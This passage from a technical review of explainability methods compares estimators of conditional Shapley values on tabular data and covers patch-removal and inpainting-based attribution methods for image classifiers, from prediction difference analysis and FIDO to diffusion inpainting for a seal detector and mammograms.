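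$$f(x)=\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{8}\beta_j\cos(x_j)+\gamma_1g(x_1,x_2)+\gamma_2g(x_3,x_4),\qquad g(a,b)=ab+ab^2+a^2b,$$

plus random noise. TabPFN was the best of the regression methods, and at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9 it also beat VAEAC and the conditional inference trees. The Gaussian samplers still did better, with the advantage of a correct assumption about the data.

By default, TabPFN averages eight predictions made from slightly altered inputs. Using one prediction instead of eight reduced the total time from 210 to 64 seconds with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

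For real data, Olsen and Christensen reused the 2024 study's datasets, test rows and the models being explained. The table below gives coalition errors for some of the methods. The earlier results come from that study's preprint, *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023). "Separate" means one model per coalition. The TabPFN ranges cover different versions and settings.

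| Method | Abalone (8 features) | Diabetes (10) | Wine (11) | Adult (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained model | Projection pursuit | Linear | Random forest | Boosted trees |
| Marginal removal | 9.144 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| VAEAC | 1.180 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate projection pursuit | 1.185 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
| Separate random forests | 1.259 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| Separate boosted trees | 1.213 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
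| Separate TabPFN | 1.142–1.148 | 0.125–0.126 | 0.129–0.145 | 0.029–0.030 |

On Abalone, TabPFN beat the best earlier method, VAEAC, by 3.3% and took about 4 minutes instead of 12 hours. The times are not directly comparable, because TabPFN ran on a graphics card and VAEAC on a laptop processor. VAEAC was also slow compared with separate projection pursuit regressions, which scored 1.185 in about three and a half minutes on the same laptop. TabPFN's more useful advantage may be that it did well without having the same form as the explained model.

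The abstract describes TabPFN as "only marginally worse" than the best method wherever it does not win, which is hard to reconcile with the Wine results. Random forests reduced the coalition error from 0.145 under marginal removal to 0.071, and boosted trees reduced it to 0.082. The best version of TabPFN reached 0.129, about a fifth of the forests' improvement, and the worst was no better than marginal removal. TabPFN took between 8 and 29 minutes, compared with under two hours for boosted trees and more than nine for the forests, but a fast estimate is of little use if it captures only a little of the dependence between the features.

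The description fits the Adult data better, where TabPFN scored 0.029 or 0.030 and boosted trees 0.026. The boosted trees took 35 days of processor time, and TabPFN took between 11 hours and three days. But Olsen and colleagues had already found that random forests with default settings scored 0.028 after about 13 hours of training. The test set contained only 162 people, so differences of 0.001 or 0.002 may be due to chance.

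The direct set-up, in which TabPFN is given complete rows as context and then predicts from rows with blanks, performed badly. One version had errors of 0.404 on Diabetes, 0.237 on Wine and 0.072 on Adult, all much worse than marginal removal. On Abalone its error was 6.1, which is better than marginal removal but about five times that of the better methods.

### Why the estimator should resemble the model

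The Wine results fit the rule that a regression used to estimate $v(S)$ should resemble the model being explained. That model was a random forest, and tree-based regressions estimated its conditional averages best.

This is because $v(S)$ averages the output over the hidden features only. Suppose a model returns 1 when $x_1$ exceeds 2 and 0 otherwise. If $x_1$ is visible, $v(S)$ has the same jump at 2, which a tree can reproduce with one split but a smooth regression will blur. If only a correlated feature $x_2$ is visible, $v(S)$ is the probability that $x_1$ exceeds 2, which rises smoothly with $x_2$, and the tree loses its advantage. The rule should therefore matter most for large coalitions, which leave few features to average over.

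The estimator must also be flexible enough. In the simulations, separate linear regressions did very well on a linear model but poorly when the model included interactions. Additive models, which fit one curve per feature, handled curved effects but did worse when features interacted.

The evidence for the rule is uneven. In Olsen and colleagues' simulations, boosted trees beat projection pursuit at explaining a random forest, but only by a tiny margin. On Abalone, TabPFN beat projection pursuit at explaining a projection pursuit model. A matching form is a good first choice, but other forms are worth testing.

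The rule does not apply to samplers, because they run the original model on each completed input. This may be why VAEAC did reasonably well on all four datasets.

### Confidence intervals for conditional importance

The coalition error compares estimators but says nothing about the uncertainty of a particular score. In September 2026, Gnasso proposed confidence intervals for conditional importance across a whole dataset. The method starts from the unavoidable variance,

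$$U(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(X)\mid X_S)\big].$$

$U$ falls from the full variance of the output when no features are known to zero when all are known. The importance of a feature is the average drop in $U$ when that feature becomes known, over all possible orders of revealing the features.

To estimate it, Gnasso divides the rows into three parts, fits a Gaussian copula to two of them and uses the copula to compute each feature's contribution for every row in the third. Gnasso repeats this so that each part is held out once. A feature's importance is its average contribution over all $n$ rows, and the 95% interval is this average plus or minus $1.96\,s/\sqrt n$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the contributions. Splitting the random draws in two, as described earlier, removes the bias from squaring a noisy estimate.

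Gnasso tested the intervals on simulated datasets of 500 rows. With five independent features, the intervals contained the true importance 91% to 96% of the time. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage fell to 73% and 68% for those two, because the formula underestimates how much the estimates vary. More data did not solve the problem. An incorrect copula also reduced coverage, to 80% and 88% for the two features whose dependence it misrepresented.

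Gnasso recommends that, when features have correlations of about 0.9 or more, analysts report one importance for the whole correlated group or measure the uncertainty by repeating the analysis on resampled data. Doing this at lower correlations too would be wise, since coverage for one feature had already fallen to 78% at a correlation of 0.6.

A feature can have a narrow interval well above zero even if the model does not use it. In another simulation, the model ignored $x_2$, which had a correlation of 0.8 with a feature the model did use. The method found $x_2$ significant in all 60 simulated datasets, which is correct for conditional importance.

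### A checking procedure

An analyst who has chosen conditional removal for a table can check the estimates as follows:

1. Set aside test rows that neither the explained model nor the estimator has seen, since a surrogate may have memorised its training rows.
2. Compute the coalition error on the test rows for the estimator, for marginal removal and for a constant guess equal to the model's average output. In the two-feature example, the constant guess scores 0.136. An estimator that does worse than the constant guess is not usable.
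3. Try at least one other kind of estimator, including one that resembles the explained model. With TabPFN alone, an analyst of the Wine data might have concluded that the features were nearly independent, because the estimates were hardly better than marginal removal.
4. Break the error down by coalition size. Leave-one-out scores, for example, depend only on coalitions with a single feature missing, so an average over all coalitions can hide the errors that matter.
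5. Compare estimators row by row on the same test inputs, to see whether the difference is consistent or comes from a few rows.
6. If the stakes justify it, generate artificial rows from a fitted Gaussian copula and run the explained model on them. The correct $v(S)$ for these rows can be computed to any precision, which gives an estimation error and not just a ranking. The result is only a rough guide to the real data, whose dependence may be more complicated.
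7. Compute the attributions with the two best estimators and compare the top-ranked features, especially for unusual inputs. If the rankings differ because correlated features trade places, give the group one combined score.

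## Removing image patches by conditional sampling

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, far more than the table samplers described above can handle. Removing a single pixel should also barely change a classifier's output. Prediction difference analysis, an early way of applying conditional removal to image classifiers, therefore removes small square patches one at a time and fills each with values that fit the pixels just around it.

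### From unknown features to unknown patches

*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) built the method on 2008 work by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, who proposed three ways to make a feature unknown. The first is to enter it as "unknown", but few classifiers accept this. The second is to retrain the classifier without it, but a deep network would then need a new training run for every patch. The third, conditional removal, is to average the prediction over the values the feature might take given the others. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko approximated this with marginal removal. In an image, that means pasting in the patch from the same position in other photographs, so a piece of a saxophone may end up in a blue sky.

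Zintgraf and colleagues went back to the conditional version and made it manageable with two assumptions. A pixel depends mainly on its close neighbours, and it depends on them in the same way everywhere in the image. One multivariate Gaussian over small patches can then serve for every position. The procedure is:

1. Pick a patch of $k\times k$ pixels and a larger patch of $l\times l$ pixels that contains it. The usual settings are $k=10$ and $l=14$, which leave a border two pixels wide when the inner patch is centred.
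2. Draw new values for the inner patch from the Gaussian, given the border. The formulas are the same as for tables.
3. Run the classifier on the altered image and record the probability of class $c$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times and average the probabilities.
5. Convert the change in probability into a score and add it to every pixel in the inner patch.
6. Move the patch by one pixel and start again. At the end, divide each pixel's total by the number of patches that covered it, which is 100 for most pixels.

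With three colour channels, the sampler has to fill in 300 numbers from 288 known ones. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, fitted the Gaussian to about 25,000 patches from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

### Weight of evidence

The score in step 5 is the weight of evidence, the change in the logarithm of the odds:

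$$\mathrm{WE}=\log_2\frac{p(c\mid x)}{1-p(c\mid x)}-\log_2\frac{p(c\mid x_{\setminus w})}{1-p(c\mid x_{\setminus w})},$$

where $c$ is the class, $w$ is the removed patch and $x_{\setminus w}$ is the rest of the image. Suppose the probability of "cockatoo" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 without the patch. The odds fall from 9 to 1.5, so the score is $\log_2 9-\log_2 1.5$, or about 2.58 bits. Each bit corresponds to halving the odds.

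Using odds gives more weight to changes near certainty. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.96 scores 2.04 bits, but a fall from 0.53 to 0.50 scores only 0.17. A probability of exactly 0 or 1 would give an infinite score, so the method first adjusts all probabilities slightly to avoid these values. With a million training images and 1,000 classes, a probability of 1 becomes about 0.999.

A negative score means the classifier becomes more confident when the patch is removed. In a photograph of a cockatoo, the bird's face supported the correct class, while parts of its body counted against it. Zintgraf and colleagues think the classifier took the body as a sign of its second choice, a white wolf.

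Because the probabilities of all classes add up to 1, a patch can also score highly by making a rival class less likely. For one network, the basket of a hot-air balloon scored highly, and the second most likely class was parachute. Tracking the network's raw score for the class, before the last layer converts the scores into probabilities, removes the influence of rivals. In an image of an elephant, the maps based on raw scores looked much the same for three kinds of elephant, but the maps based on probabilities differed, and the ears distinguished the three kinds.

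### What conditional sampling changed

A 224 by 224 image has 46,225 patch positions, so ten samples at each require about 460,000 model runs. On a graphics card, one image took 20 minutes with the AlexNet network, 30 with GoogLeNet and 70 with VGG. The 2016 version used 20 samples and took up to five hours. Zintgraf and colleagues then switched to ten because they saw no significant difference with more.

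The researchers compared marginal and conditional sampling on photographs of an ostrich and a saxophone. Conditional sampling concentrated the high scores more around the object, while marginal sampling also gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours. They report the same tendency throughout their experiments and used only conditional sampling from then on.

The researchers judged one kind of map more specific than the other only by eye, without a deletion test or any other measurement. A map that follows an object's outline can look convincing even when the classifier is using the background. AlexNet, for example, seemed to rely on the sky to recognise the balloon, and if it did, a map confined to the balloon would have been wrong.

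They chose the patch size by eye as well. Small patches gave sharp maps whose positive and negative scores were hard to interpret, and very large patches gave blurry maps. The researchers were surprised that removing even a single pixel had a measurable effect.

### What a patch needs to score highly

Under conditional sampling, a patch scores highly only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours. If a patch in the middle of a black cat's back is removed, the sampler fills it with more black fur, the classifier's output hardly changes, and the patch scores close to zero even if the classifier relies heavily on black fur. As described earlier, predictable features lose credit this way, and the loss is severe in photographs because neighbouring pixels are so alike.

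When Zintgraf and colleagues removed single pixels in their 2016 paper, the top 5% by score lay mostly along the outlines of objects. A map of the classifier's gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to small changes in each pixel, mainly marked the objects themselves. Pixels are hardest to guess from their surroundings along outlines, so a map made by removing single pixels partly shows where the image is unpredictable.

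Like other leave-one-out scores, the method underrates redundant features. If either of a dog's ears is enough to identify the breed, removing one barely changes the prediction. The documentation of *Explanation of Predictions for Classification and Regression Models*, a software package that includes the 2008 method, warns about this problem.

In return, the method never gives credit to a patch that the model doesn't use, because refilling it cannot change the output. Conditional Shapley values, as explained earlier, lack this guarantee.

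### What a small local Gaussian misses

The sampler assumes that, given the border, a patch is independent of the rest of the image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also notes the method's conditional independence assumptions. But distant pixels carry information about the patch too. If a patch covers a dog's eye, the two-pixel border shows only fur, so the sampler fills in something like fur, even though the rest of the photograph, including the other eye, makes it almost certain that an eye belongs there.

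Exact conditional removal would replace an eye with another eye, so the eye would receive a low score. The narrow border therefore makes the map less accurate as an estimate of the conditional value, but probably more useful to someone who wants to know whether the classifier uses eyes. Zintgraf and colleagues expected better generative models to improve the results by giving even less weight to predictable pixels. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the explanation should describe the model or the data. This question also matters for the neural inpainters that later replaced the Gaussian.

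The Gaussian's fixed spread, already a weakness for tabular data, causes a separate problem for images. The sampler adds as much random variation to a clear sky as to a hedge, so a patch of sky may receive texture that no sky has. The method then counts any resulting change in the classifier's output as evidence that the original patch mattered.

The assumption that position doesn't matter fails for images with a fixed layout. Zintgraf and colleagues also explained a simple classifier that distinguished brain scans of HIV patients from those of healthy people with 69.3% accuracy. The scans are aligned, so the same coordinates show the same part of the brain in everyone. When the sampler also accounted for position in the scan, the maps became slightly easier to interpret. The researchers don't claim that the maps are medically valid.

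### One run per patch instead of ten

Zhou and Kainz (2018), in *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results*, found that with ten samples per patch, drawing the values for one image took about five minutes, while running VGG on the results took about 172 minutes on their graphics card. For each patch, they therefore use a single fill, the patch's mean given the border, and run the classifier once, which makes the method about ten times faster.

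Zhou and Kainz argue that filling an image patch with a single best guess works because a small patch changes the network's internal values only a little. In tables, the same approach can give badly wrong answers. Their derivation starts at the output. Suppose there are two classes, and one of them has probability 0.9 under one completion and 0.3 under another. The ordinary average is 0.6. Averaging the raw scores and then converting the result into a probability gives 0.66, which is close enough for many purposes. They then move the averaging step back through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels. Moving it through linear layers adds no error, and moving it through most other layers adds only a small error when the inputs vary little.

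They checked this on 200 images by comparing the one-run estimate with an average over 500 samples, and the error was close to zero for more than half of the images. But they used the same patch location in every image and didn't choose it for its importance. Most patches barely affect the output however they are filled, so the test gives little evidence about the estimate's accuracy for the patches that matter most.

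Zhou and Kainz also disagree that ten samples are enough. In a photograph of a swimsuit, the original method gave its highest scores to a large area of wall, while theirs concentrated on the person. When they replaced the exact mean in their own method with the average of ten random samples, the wall received high scores again. Sampling noise is therefore a likely cause, although the comparison rests on a few images. They acknowledge that they cannot confirm that the classifier uses the regions they highlight, because no general quantitative test existed.

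An even faster version needs one forward and one backward pass through the network for the whole image. It multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the gap between the pixel's value and its predicted value:

$$a_i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i-\tilde x_i).$$

For a linear model this equals the conditional leave-one-out score given earlier. For VGG the maps were noisy and hard to interpret.

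### PredDiff and interactions between features

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021), in *PredDiff*, turn the method into a general framework that works with any group of features and any infiller. Their main addition is a score for interactions. Write $\Delta(A)$ for the fall in the model's output when a group of features $A$ is removed. The joint effect of two groups is what remains of their combined effect after subtracting the separate ones:

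$$J(A,B)=\Delta(A\cup B)-\Delta(A)-\Delta(B).$$

Take two binary features that are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and explain the input (1,1):

| Model | $\Delta(x_1)$ | $\Delta(x_2)$ | $\Delta(x_1,x_2)$ | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ or $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

In the "or" model, each feature alone scores zero because the other is enough to keep the prediction the same. The joint effect recovers the missing 0.25. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used this example to argue against removing features one at a time. In the "and" model, the joint effect is negative because both single scores include the same loss. More generally, *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves that a feature's prediction difference contains every interaction that involves it.

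When PredDiff removes only $A$, it samples values for $A$ without conditioning on $B$, even though $B$ stays in the input. Otherwise, two correlated features could appear to interact in a model that only adds their effects.

For classifiers, Blücher and colleagues replace the odds with the probability itself, so the score becomes $\log_2 p(c\mid x)-\log_2 p(c\mid x_{\setminus w})$. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 then scores 0.58 bits instead of 2.58. They argue that two features should have no joint effect if they are independent given the class and the remaining features. If the infiller draws the two features separately, their joint effect is zero with log probabilities but generally not with log odds. For single patches in one image, both scores give the same ranking, since each rises as the probability after removal falls.

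The computation grows in proportion to the number of groups or pairs examined. Blücher and colleagues tested how well PredDiff and sampled Shapley values separated relevant from irrelevant features in simulated data with 25 features, ten of which mattered. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, PredDiff reached 0.92 with ten model runs per score and 0.93 with 600, while Shapley values reached 0.57 and 0.80. The target was a sum of squares and products, which suits a method that removes one feature at a time. Finding the interacting pairs was harder, and with 600 runs PredDiff reached 0.72 and the Shapley version 0.56.

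Infilling is also easier for PredDiff because it replaces only one or two regions. A typical Shapley coalition leaves half the image to fill, which simple samplers do badly.

On handwritten digits, with a variational autoencoder as the infiller, the blank gap that distinguishes a 5 scored highly and interacted strongly with the corner enclosing it. Marginal removal gave similar scores for single regions but less clear interactions. The researchers also examined five photographs of birds, where the largest interactions were between the regions with the highest individual scores. However, they filled each region of these photographs with a single colour drawn from the image. A flat patch of colour is rarely a plausible part of a bird, so some of the measured interactions may be caused by the patches themselves.

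## Filling masked image regions with generative models

Neural inpainters learn from many photographs how to complete a missing region from the rest of the image, so they can plausibly fill a gap the size of a bird or a tumour, which a small Gaussian cannot. With an inpainter, an explanation method can remove large or scattered regions and search for the ones that matter. Chang, Creager and colleagues did this in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) with FIDO, short for "fill in the dropout region".

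### How FIDO searches for a region

Prediction difference analysis scores patches one at a time. FIDO looks for a single region, possibly in several pieces, that accounts for the prediction. It can't try every region, since an image with 50,176 pixels has $2^{50,176}$ of them, so it gives each pixel $u$ a probability $\theta_u$ of being kept and improves these probabilities step by step:

1. Set every $\theta_u$ to 0.5.
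2. Draw several random masks $z$. Each mask keeps pixel $u$ ($z_u=1$) with probability $\theta_u$ and otherwise drops it ($z_u=0$).
3. For each mask, have the inpainter fill the dropped pixels with new values $\hat x$. The completed image is
$$\phi(x,z)=z\odot x+(1-z)\odot\hat x,$$
where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel.
4. Run the classifier on the completed images and compute the objective.
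5. Use the gradient of the objective to adjust $\theta$, and return to step 2. FIDO does this 300 times.

The gradient in step 5 is uninformative if the mask contains only zeros and ones, because a tiny change in $\theta_u$ usually leaves such a mask unchanged. FIDO therefore replaces each draw with a smooth approximation that is nearly always close to 0 or 1 but shifts slightly with $\theta_u$. The resulting gradients are biased but usable. FIDO also learns $\theta$ on a coarse 56 by 56 grid and penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring cells, both of which reduce isolated specks in the map.

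There are two possible objectives. Let $s$ be the log odds of the class being explained. The deletion objective looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction, and the preservation objective looks for the smallest region that is enough to keep it:

$$L_{\text{delete}}=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[s(\phi(x,z))+\lambda\sum_u(1-z_u)\Big],\qquad L_{\text{preserve}}=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[-s(\phi(x,z))+\lambda\sum_u z_u\Big].$$

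(The paper prints the two penalties the other way round, which does not fit its definition of the mask.) FIDO minimises one of these. The constant $\lambda$ controls how heavily FIDO penalises a larger region. At the usual value of 0.001, keeping 1,000 more pixels is worthwhile if it raises the log odds by at least one, for example by raising the probability from 0.77 to 0.90.

The two objectives treat redundant features differently. If either of a dog's ears is enough to identify the breed, the deletion objective has to remove both, so both appear in the map. Keeping one ear is enough for the preservation objective, so the map may leave out the other even though the classifier uses it just as readily.

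Chang and colleagues nevertheless chose preservation for most of their experiments, because the deletion maps contained more specks unrelated to the object. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a strange pattern can lower the probability of the correct class by raising that of any of the other 999. It is much less likely to raise the probability of one particular class.

### Six ways to fill the gap

Chang and colleagues ran FIDO with six kinds of fill on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The strongest inpainter was DeepFill, a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained to produce images that a second network would misclassify as real.

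They scored the maps in two ways. Localisation error is the share of images in which a box around the highlighted pixels fails to match a human annotator's box. A match requires the overlap to be more than half of the area that the two boxes cover together. The saliency metric crops the image to the highlighted box, enlarges the crop and runs the classifier on it:

$$\log\max(\text{area},\,0.05)-\log p(c\mid\text{crop}),$$

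where area is the box's share of the image. A small box that the classifier still recognises gets a low score. Lower is better on both measures.

| Fill | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour of the training images | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blurred original | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby visible pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
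| DeepFill | 57.0% | −0.021 |

DeepFill was by far the best on the saliency metric but the worst at localisation. Even a fixed box in the middle of every image had a localisation error of only 46.9%. Chang and colleagues argue that a compact map of the pixels a classifier needs, such as an animal's head, should not be expected to fill a box drawn around the whole animal. That is fair, but the saliency metric is also biased, because it favours the small, sufficient regions that the preservation objective is designed to find.

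They also removed pixels from 1,533 images in order of score, filled the gaps with DeepFill, and counted how many pixels they had to remove to lower the log odds by a given percentage. They had to remove the fewest with maps made by DeepFill. The researchers acknowledge that these maps may be better adapted to a test that uses the same inpainter, but point out that the autoencoder and the local average also beat the three cruder fills, although neither was used to fill the gaps in the test. This partly addresses the concern, but both also take their values from the surrounding pixels, as DeepFill does.

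FIDO's results depended on more than its inpainter. An older method, meaningful perturbation, learns a single mask with continuous values between 0 and 1 and uses it to blend the image with a blurred copy. On 1,000 images, this method with DeepFill added reached a saliency metric of 0.535 at best, while FIDO with DeepFill scored better, at −0.092. An inpainter needs a definite hole, so adding one to meaningful perturbation requires a cut-off for partly masked pixels, and the maps changed a lot with the choice of cut-off.

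### Adding an inpainter to three older methods

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, put DeepFill into three existing methods and changed as little else as possible. They explained two ResNet-50 classifiers, one trained on ImageNet and the other on the scene dataset Places365, using 2,000 correctly classified images for each.

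Sliding-patch occlusion moves a grey square across the image. LIME divides the image into about 50 irregular patches of similar colour, called superpixels, and greys out random sets of them. In both cases, Agarwal and Nguyen replaced the grey with DeepFill's output.

Meaningful perturbation needed more work because its results were very sensitive to its settings. It was first simplified into MP2, which starts with nothing removed. At each step, MP2 removes the two cells with the largest gradients in a 28 by 28 grid, and it stops when the class probability reaches chance level. MP2's blurred fill was then replaced with an inpainted one.

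To test whether inpainting removes an object more completely than the usual fills, researchers used a segmentation network to outline the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, then filled the outline in four ways. An Inception-v3 classifier recognised 92.3% of the original photographs. It still recognised 26.4% after blurring, 13.3% after greying out, 8.9% after inpainting and 4.4% after filling with random noise. A blurred or grey bird keeps its silhouette, which is a useful clue to the species. Blur is an especially weak form of removal, since the classifier's average confidence in the original class was 0.32 even when the researchers blurred entire images.

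But noise gave the lowest accuracy, even though a bird-shaped patch of noise also has a silhouette. Accuracy can evidently fall because an image looks strange, so low accuracy does not prove that the bird was removed cleanly. The 8.9% accuracy does not prove that removal failed either, because the water or branches around a bird are clues to its species, although inpainters also sometimes redraw the object they are supposed to remove.

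The gains in the explanations themselves were mostly modest. The table shows results on ImageNet, where lower is better throughout.

| Method | Localisation error, original | Localisation error, inpainted | Deletion test, original | Deletion test, inpainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 41.9% | 38.95% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.05% | 26.55% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| MP2 | 24.4% | 24.03% | 0.153 | 0.131 |

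Inpainting improved MP2's localisation by about seven images out of 2,000. Redesigning meaningful perturbation as MP2 had already reduced its error from 29.35% to 24.4% without an inpainter. The sliding patch gained more from inpainting, but drawing a box around the whole image gives an error of 39.7%, so neither version of the sliding patch is much use for finding objects. On the saliency metric, LIME did about as well with inpainting as without it.

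The deletion scores are better evidence. The test removes pixels by setting them to zero, which should favour explanations made with grey fills, yet inpainting improved all three methods' scores on both datasets. LIME with inpainting did better than MP2 with inpainting, at 0.117 against 0.131 on ImageNet and 0.158 against 0.187 on Places365, although Agarwal and Nguyen write that MP2 with inpainting beat every other method on this test.

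They also criticise FIDO's preservation objective, which keeps the object and has the inpainter generate the background, whereas DeepFill was trained to fill a hole from what surrounds it. In 50 bird photographs, DeepFill filled the background with stray feathers and beaks. MP2 with inpainting uses deletion and did better than FIDO on every accuracy measure, which the researchers take as confirmation that deletion is the better objective. However, MP2 with ordinary blur also had a lower localisation error than FIDO (24.4% against 27.9%) and a better deletion score (0.153 against 0.164), so the objective may not explain the difference.

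### Why grey masks made LIME unstable

LIME chooses at random which superpixels to mask, so its map depends on the random seed. Agarwal and Nguyen made five maps of each image with different seeds and measured their structural similarity, which is 1 for identical maps. With 50 superpixels and 500 samples, inpainting raised the average similarity from 0.55 to 0.65. With 150 superpixels and the same number of samples, inpainting raised it from 0.16 to 0.37.

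For the other two methods, they changed a setting instead of the seed. Similarity between sliding-patch maps at different patch sizes rose from 0.70 to 0.78, but rank correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.32. For MP2 maps at different mask resolutions, similarity barely changed, from 0.476 to 0.479, while rank correlation rose from 0.52 to 0.70.

The large gain for LIME arises because the classifier assigns many images full of irregular grey pieces to a few classes. Among 100,000 such samples, it assigned 20.5% to three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood, a ruffled fungus. Those classes would have received 0.3% if the samples had been spread evenly over all 1,000 classes. With inpainted samples, the spread was almost even. The samples came from 200 images, half chosen because inpainting made their maps more stable and half because it made them less stable, so the 20.5% is not an estimate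 for typical photographs.

Once a sample looks like a puzzle, the probability of the true class is close to zero whichever superpixels are missing. LIME's linear model then has almost no variation to explain, and its weights depend on the few samples that happen not to look like puzzles. For one photograph of a white dog, the classifier labelled four out of five grey samples "paper towel". With inpainted fills, the probability of the true class stayed high unless the dog's eye was missing, and LIME ranked the eye highest with every seed.

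Grey fills can also reverse the apparent importance of two regions. In a photograph of a freight car, covering part of the car with a grey square lowered the probability from 0.83 to 0.39. Greying out pieces of the background while leaving the car visible lowered it to 0.003.

Inpainting can cause the opposite failure. On birds and other medium-sized objects, plain LIME was often more stable. In these cases the inpainted samples kept a high probability whichever regions were removed, which again left the linear model with little variation to explain.

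Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, updated the method with LaMa, a newer and fairly small inpainter, to explain an Inception-v3 classifier. They also widened each mask by up to eight pixels, because a superpixel often misses the rim of an object and LaMa can rebuild the object from the rim. In a photograph of a plaster, their method ranked the plaster first, while eight different rules for choosing a flat colour all failed to do so. However, widening a mask also removes pixels from neighbouring superpixels, which LIME's linear model still counts as present.

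Lindl and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the classifier's internal features on two sets of images and is zero when their average and spread match. Their samples scored 6.7, LIME's flat colours 30.5 and DeepFill's fills 56.5, so by this measure an inpainter can produce less realistic images than flat colours do. A low FID also doesn't show that the masked feature was removed, because an inpainter that restored every photograph perfectly would score zero.

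### Diffusion models and a seal detector

A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at a time. RePaint, an algorithm for using such a model as an inpainter, puts the visible pixels back at every step:

$$x_{t-1}=M\odot x^{\text{known}}_{t-1}+(1-M)\odot\hat x_{t-1}.$$

Here $M$ is 1 for visible pixels and 0 for the gap, $\hat x_{t-1}$ is the model's slightly cleaner image, and $x^{\text{known}}_{t-1}$ is the original with the amount of noise appropriate to that step. The new content therefore has to fit the visible pixels throughout the process. Conditional removal needs a variety of fills, and starting from different noise provides them. But each fill takes hundreds of steps, which is slow, so Lindl and colleagues avoided diffusion.

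In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used diffusion to explain a YOLOv9 network that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They outlined the detected seals with a segmentation model and filled the outlines with Stable Diffusion, which also takes written prompts. One prompt asked for a natural background without seams, and a second listed faults to avoid. They fixed the random seed to make the results reproducible. They had also tried LaMa and two other diffusion-type models, and chose Stable Diffusion by eye.

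They first removed the seals, which eliminated every detection in 36 of 44 images and lowered the average confidence from 0.70 to 0.11, counting an image with no detection as zero. When they asked for a boat in place of each seal, the model drew a plausible one in only 20 images, and the detector labelled half of those as seals. Finally, they pasted the original seals onto 15 generated backgrounds, including offices and deserts. The detector missed the seals in only 6.4% of the 660 composites, but in 31.8% of those with beach backgrounds.

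Aghakishiyeva and colleagues conclude that the detector relies on the shape of the seals rather than their surroundings. The removals alone are weak evidence because any working detector should stop reporting seals that are no longer there. The background test is stronger evidence, and the boats are the most useful finding because they reveal images worth adding to the training data. None of the edits shows which part of a seal matters, and the researchers suggest inpainting only the head or neck in future work.

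### Replacing lesions with healthy tissue

Asking for "natural background" also changes what the explanation measures. Conditional removal averages over everything that might fill the gap, which on an ice floe could include another seal. The prompt rules that out. Medical researchers do the same when they replace a suspected lesion with healthy tissue, which amounts to the value function

$$v_{\text{healthy}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S,\;X_{\bar S}\text{ is healthy}\big].$$

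Suppose a classifier gives a mammogram a 0.9 probability of cancer with a mass present and 0.1 without it, and the tissue around the masked region is distorted, which makes a mass there 60% likely. Conditional removal gives $0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.1=0.58$, so the mass scores $0.9-0.58=0.32$. Filling the region with healthy tissue gives 0.1, so the mass scores $0.9-0.1=0.8$. The larger score is more useful to a radiologist who wants to know whether the mass caused the high prediction. It also describes the model more closely, because it isn't reduced when the surrounding tissue makes a mass likely.

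The simplest way to get healthy fills is to train the inpainter on healthy scans only. Major, Lenis and colleagues (2020) did this in *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis* to explain a network that separates healthy mammograms from those with masses. They first checked the inpainter using the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random scan with a mass above a random healthy one. The AUC was 0.89 on the original scans, 0.88 after filling holes in healthy tissue, and 0.83 after filling holes in masses. Filling healthy tissue therefore barely affected the classifier's performance. But 0.83 is still far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so either the fills left some evidence of the masses or the classifier also uses other tissue.

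They then searched for the smallest smooth region whose replacement with healthy tissue lowers the score, much like the deletion objective in FIDO. The regions covered about 2% of the breast and lay along the edges of masses, which makes sense because a mass differs from normal tissue at its edge. Their centres were on average 137 pixels from the centre of the annotated mass, which is a large distance in an image of 576 by 448 pixels but smaller than the 144 to 200 pixels for a map of the network's activations.

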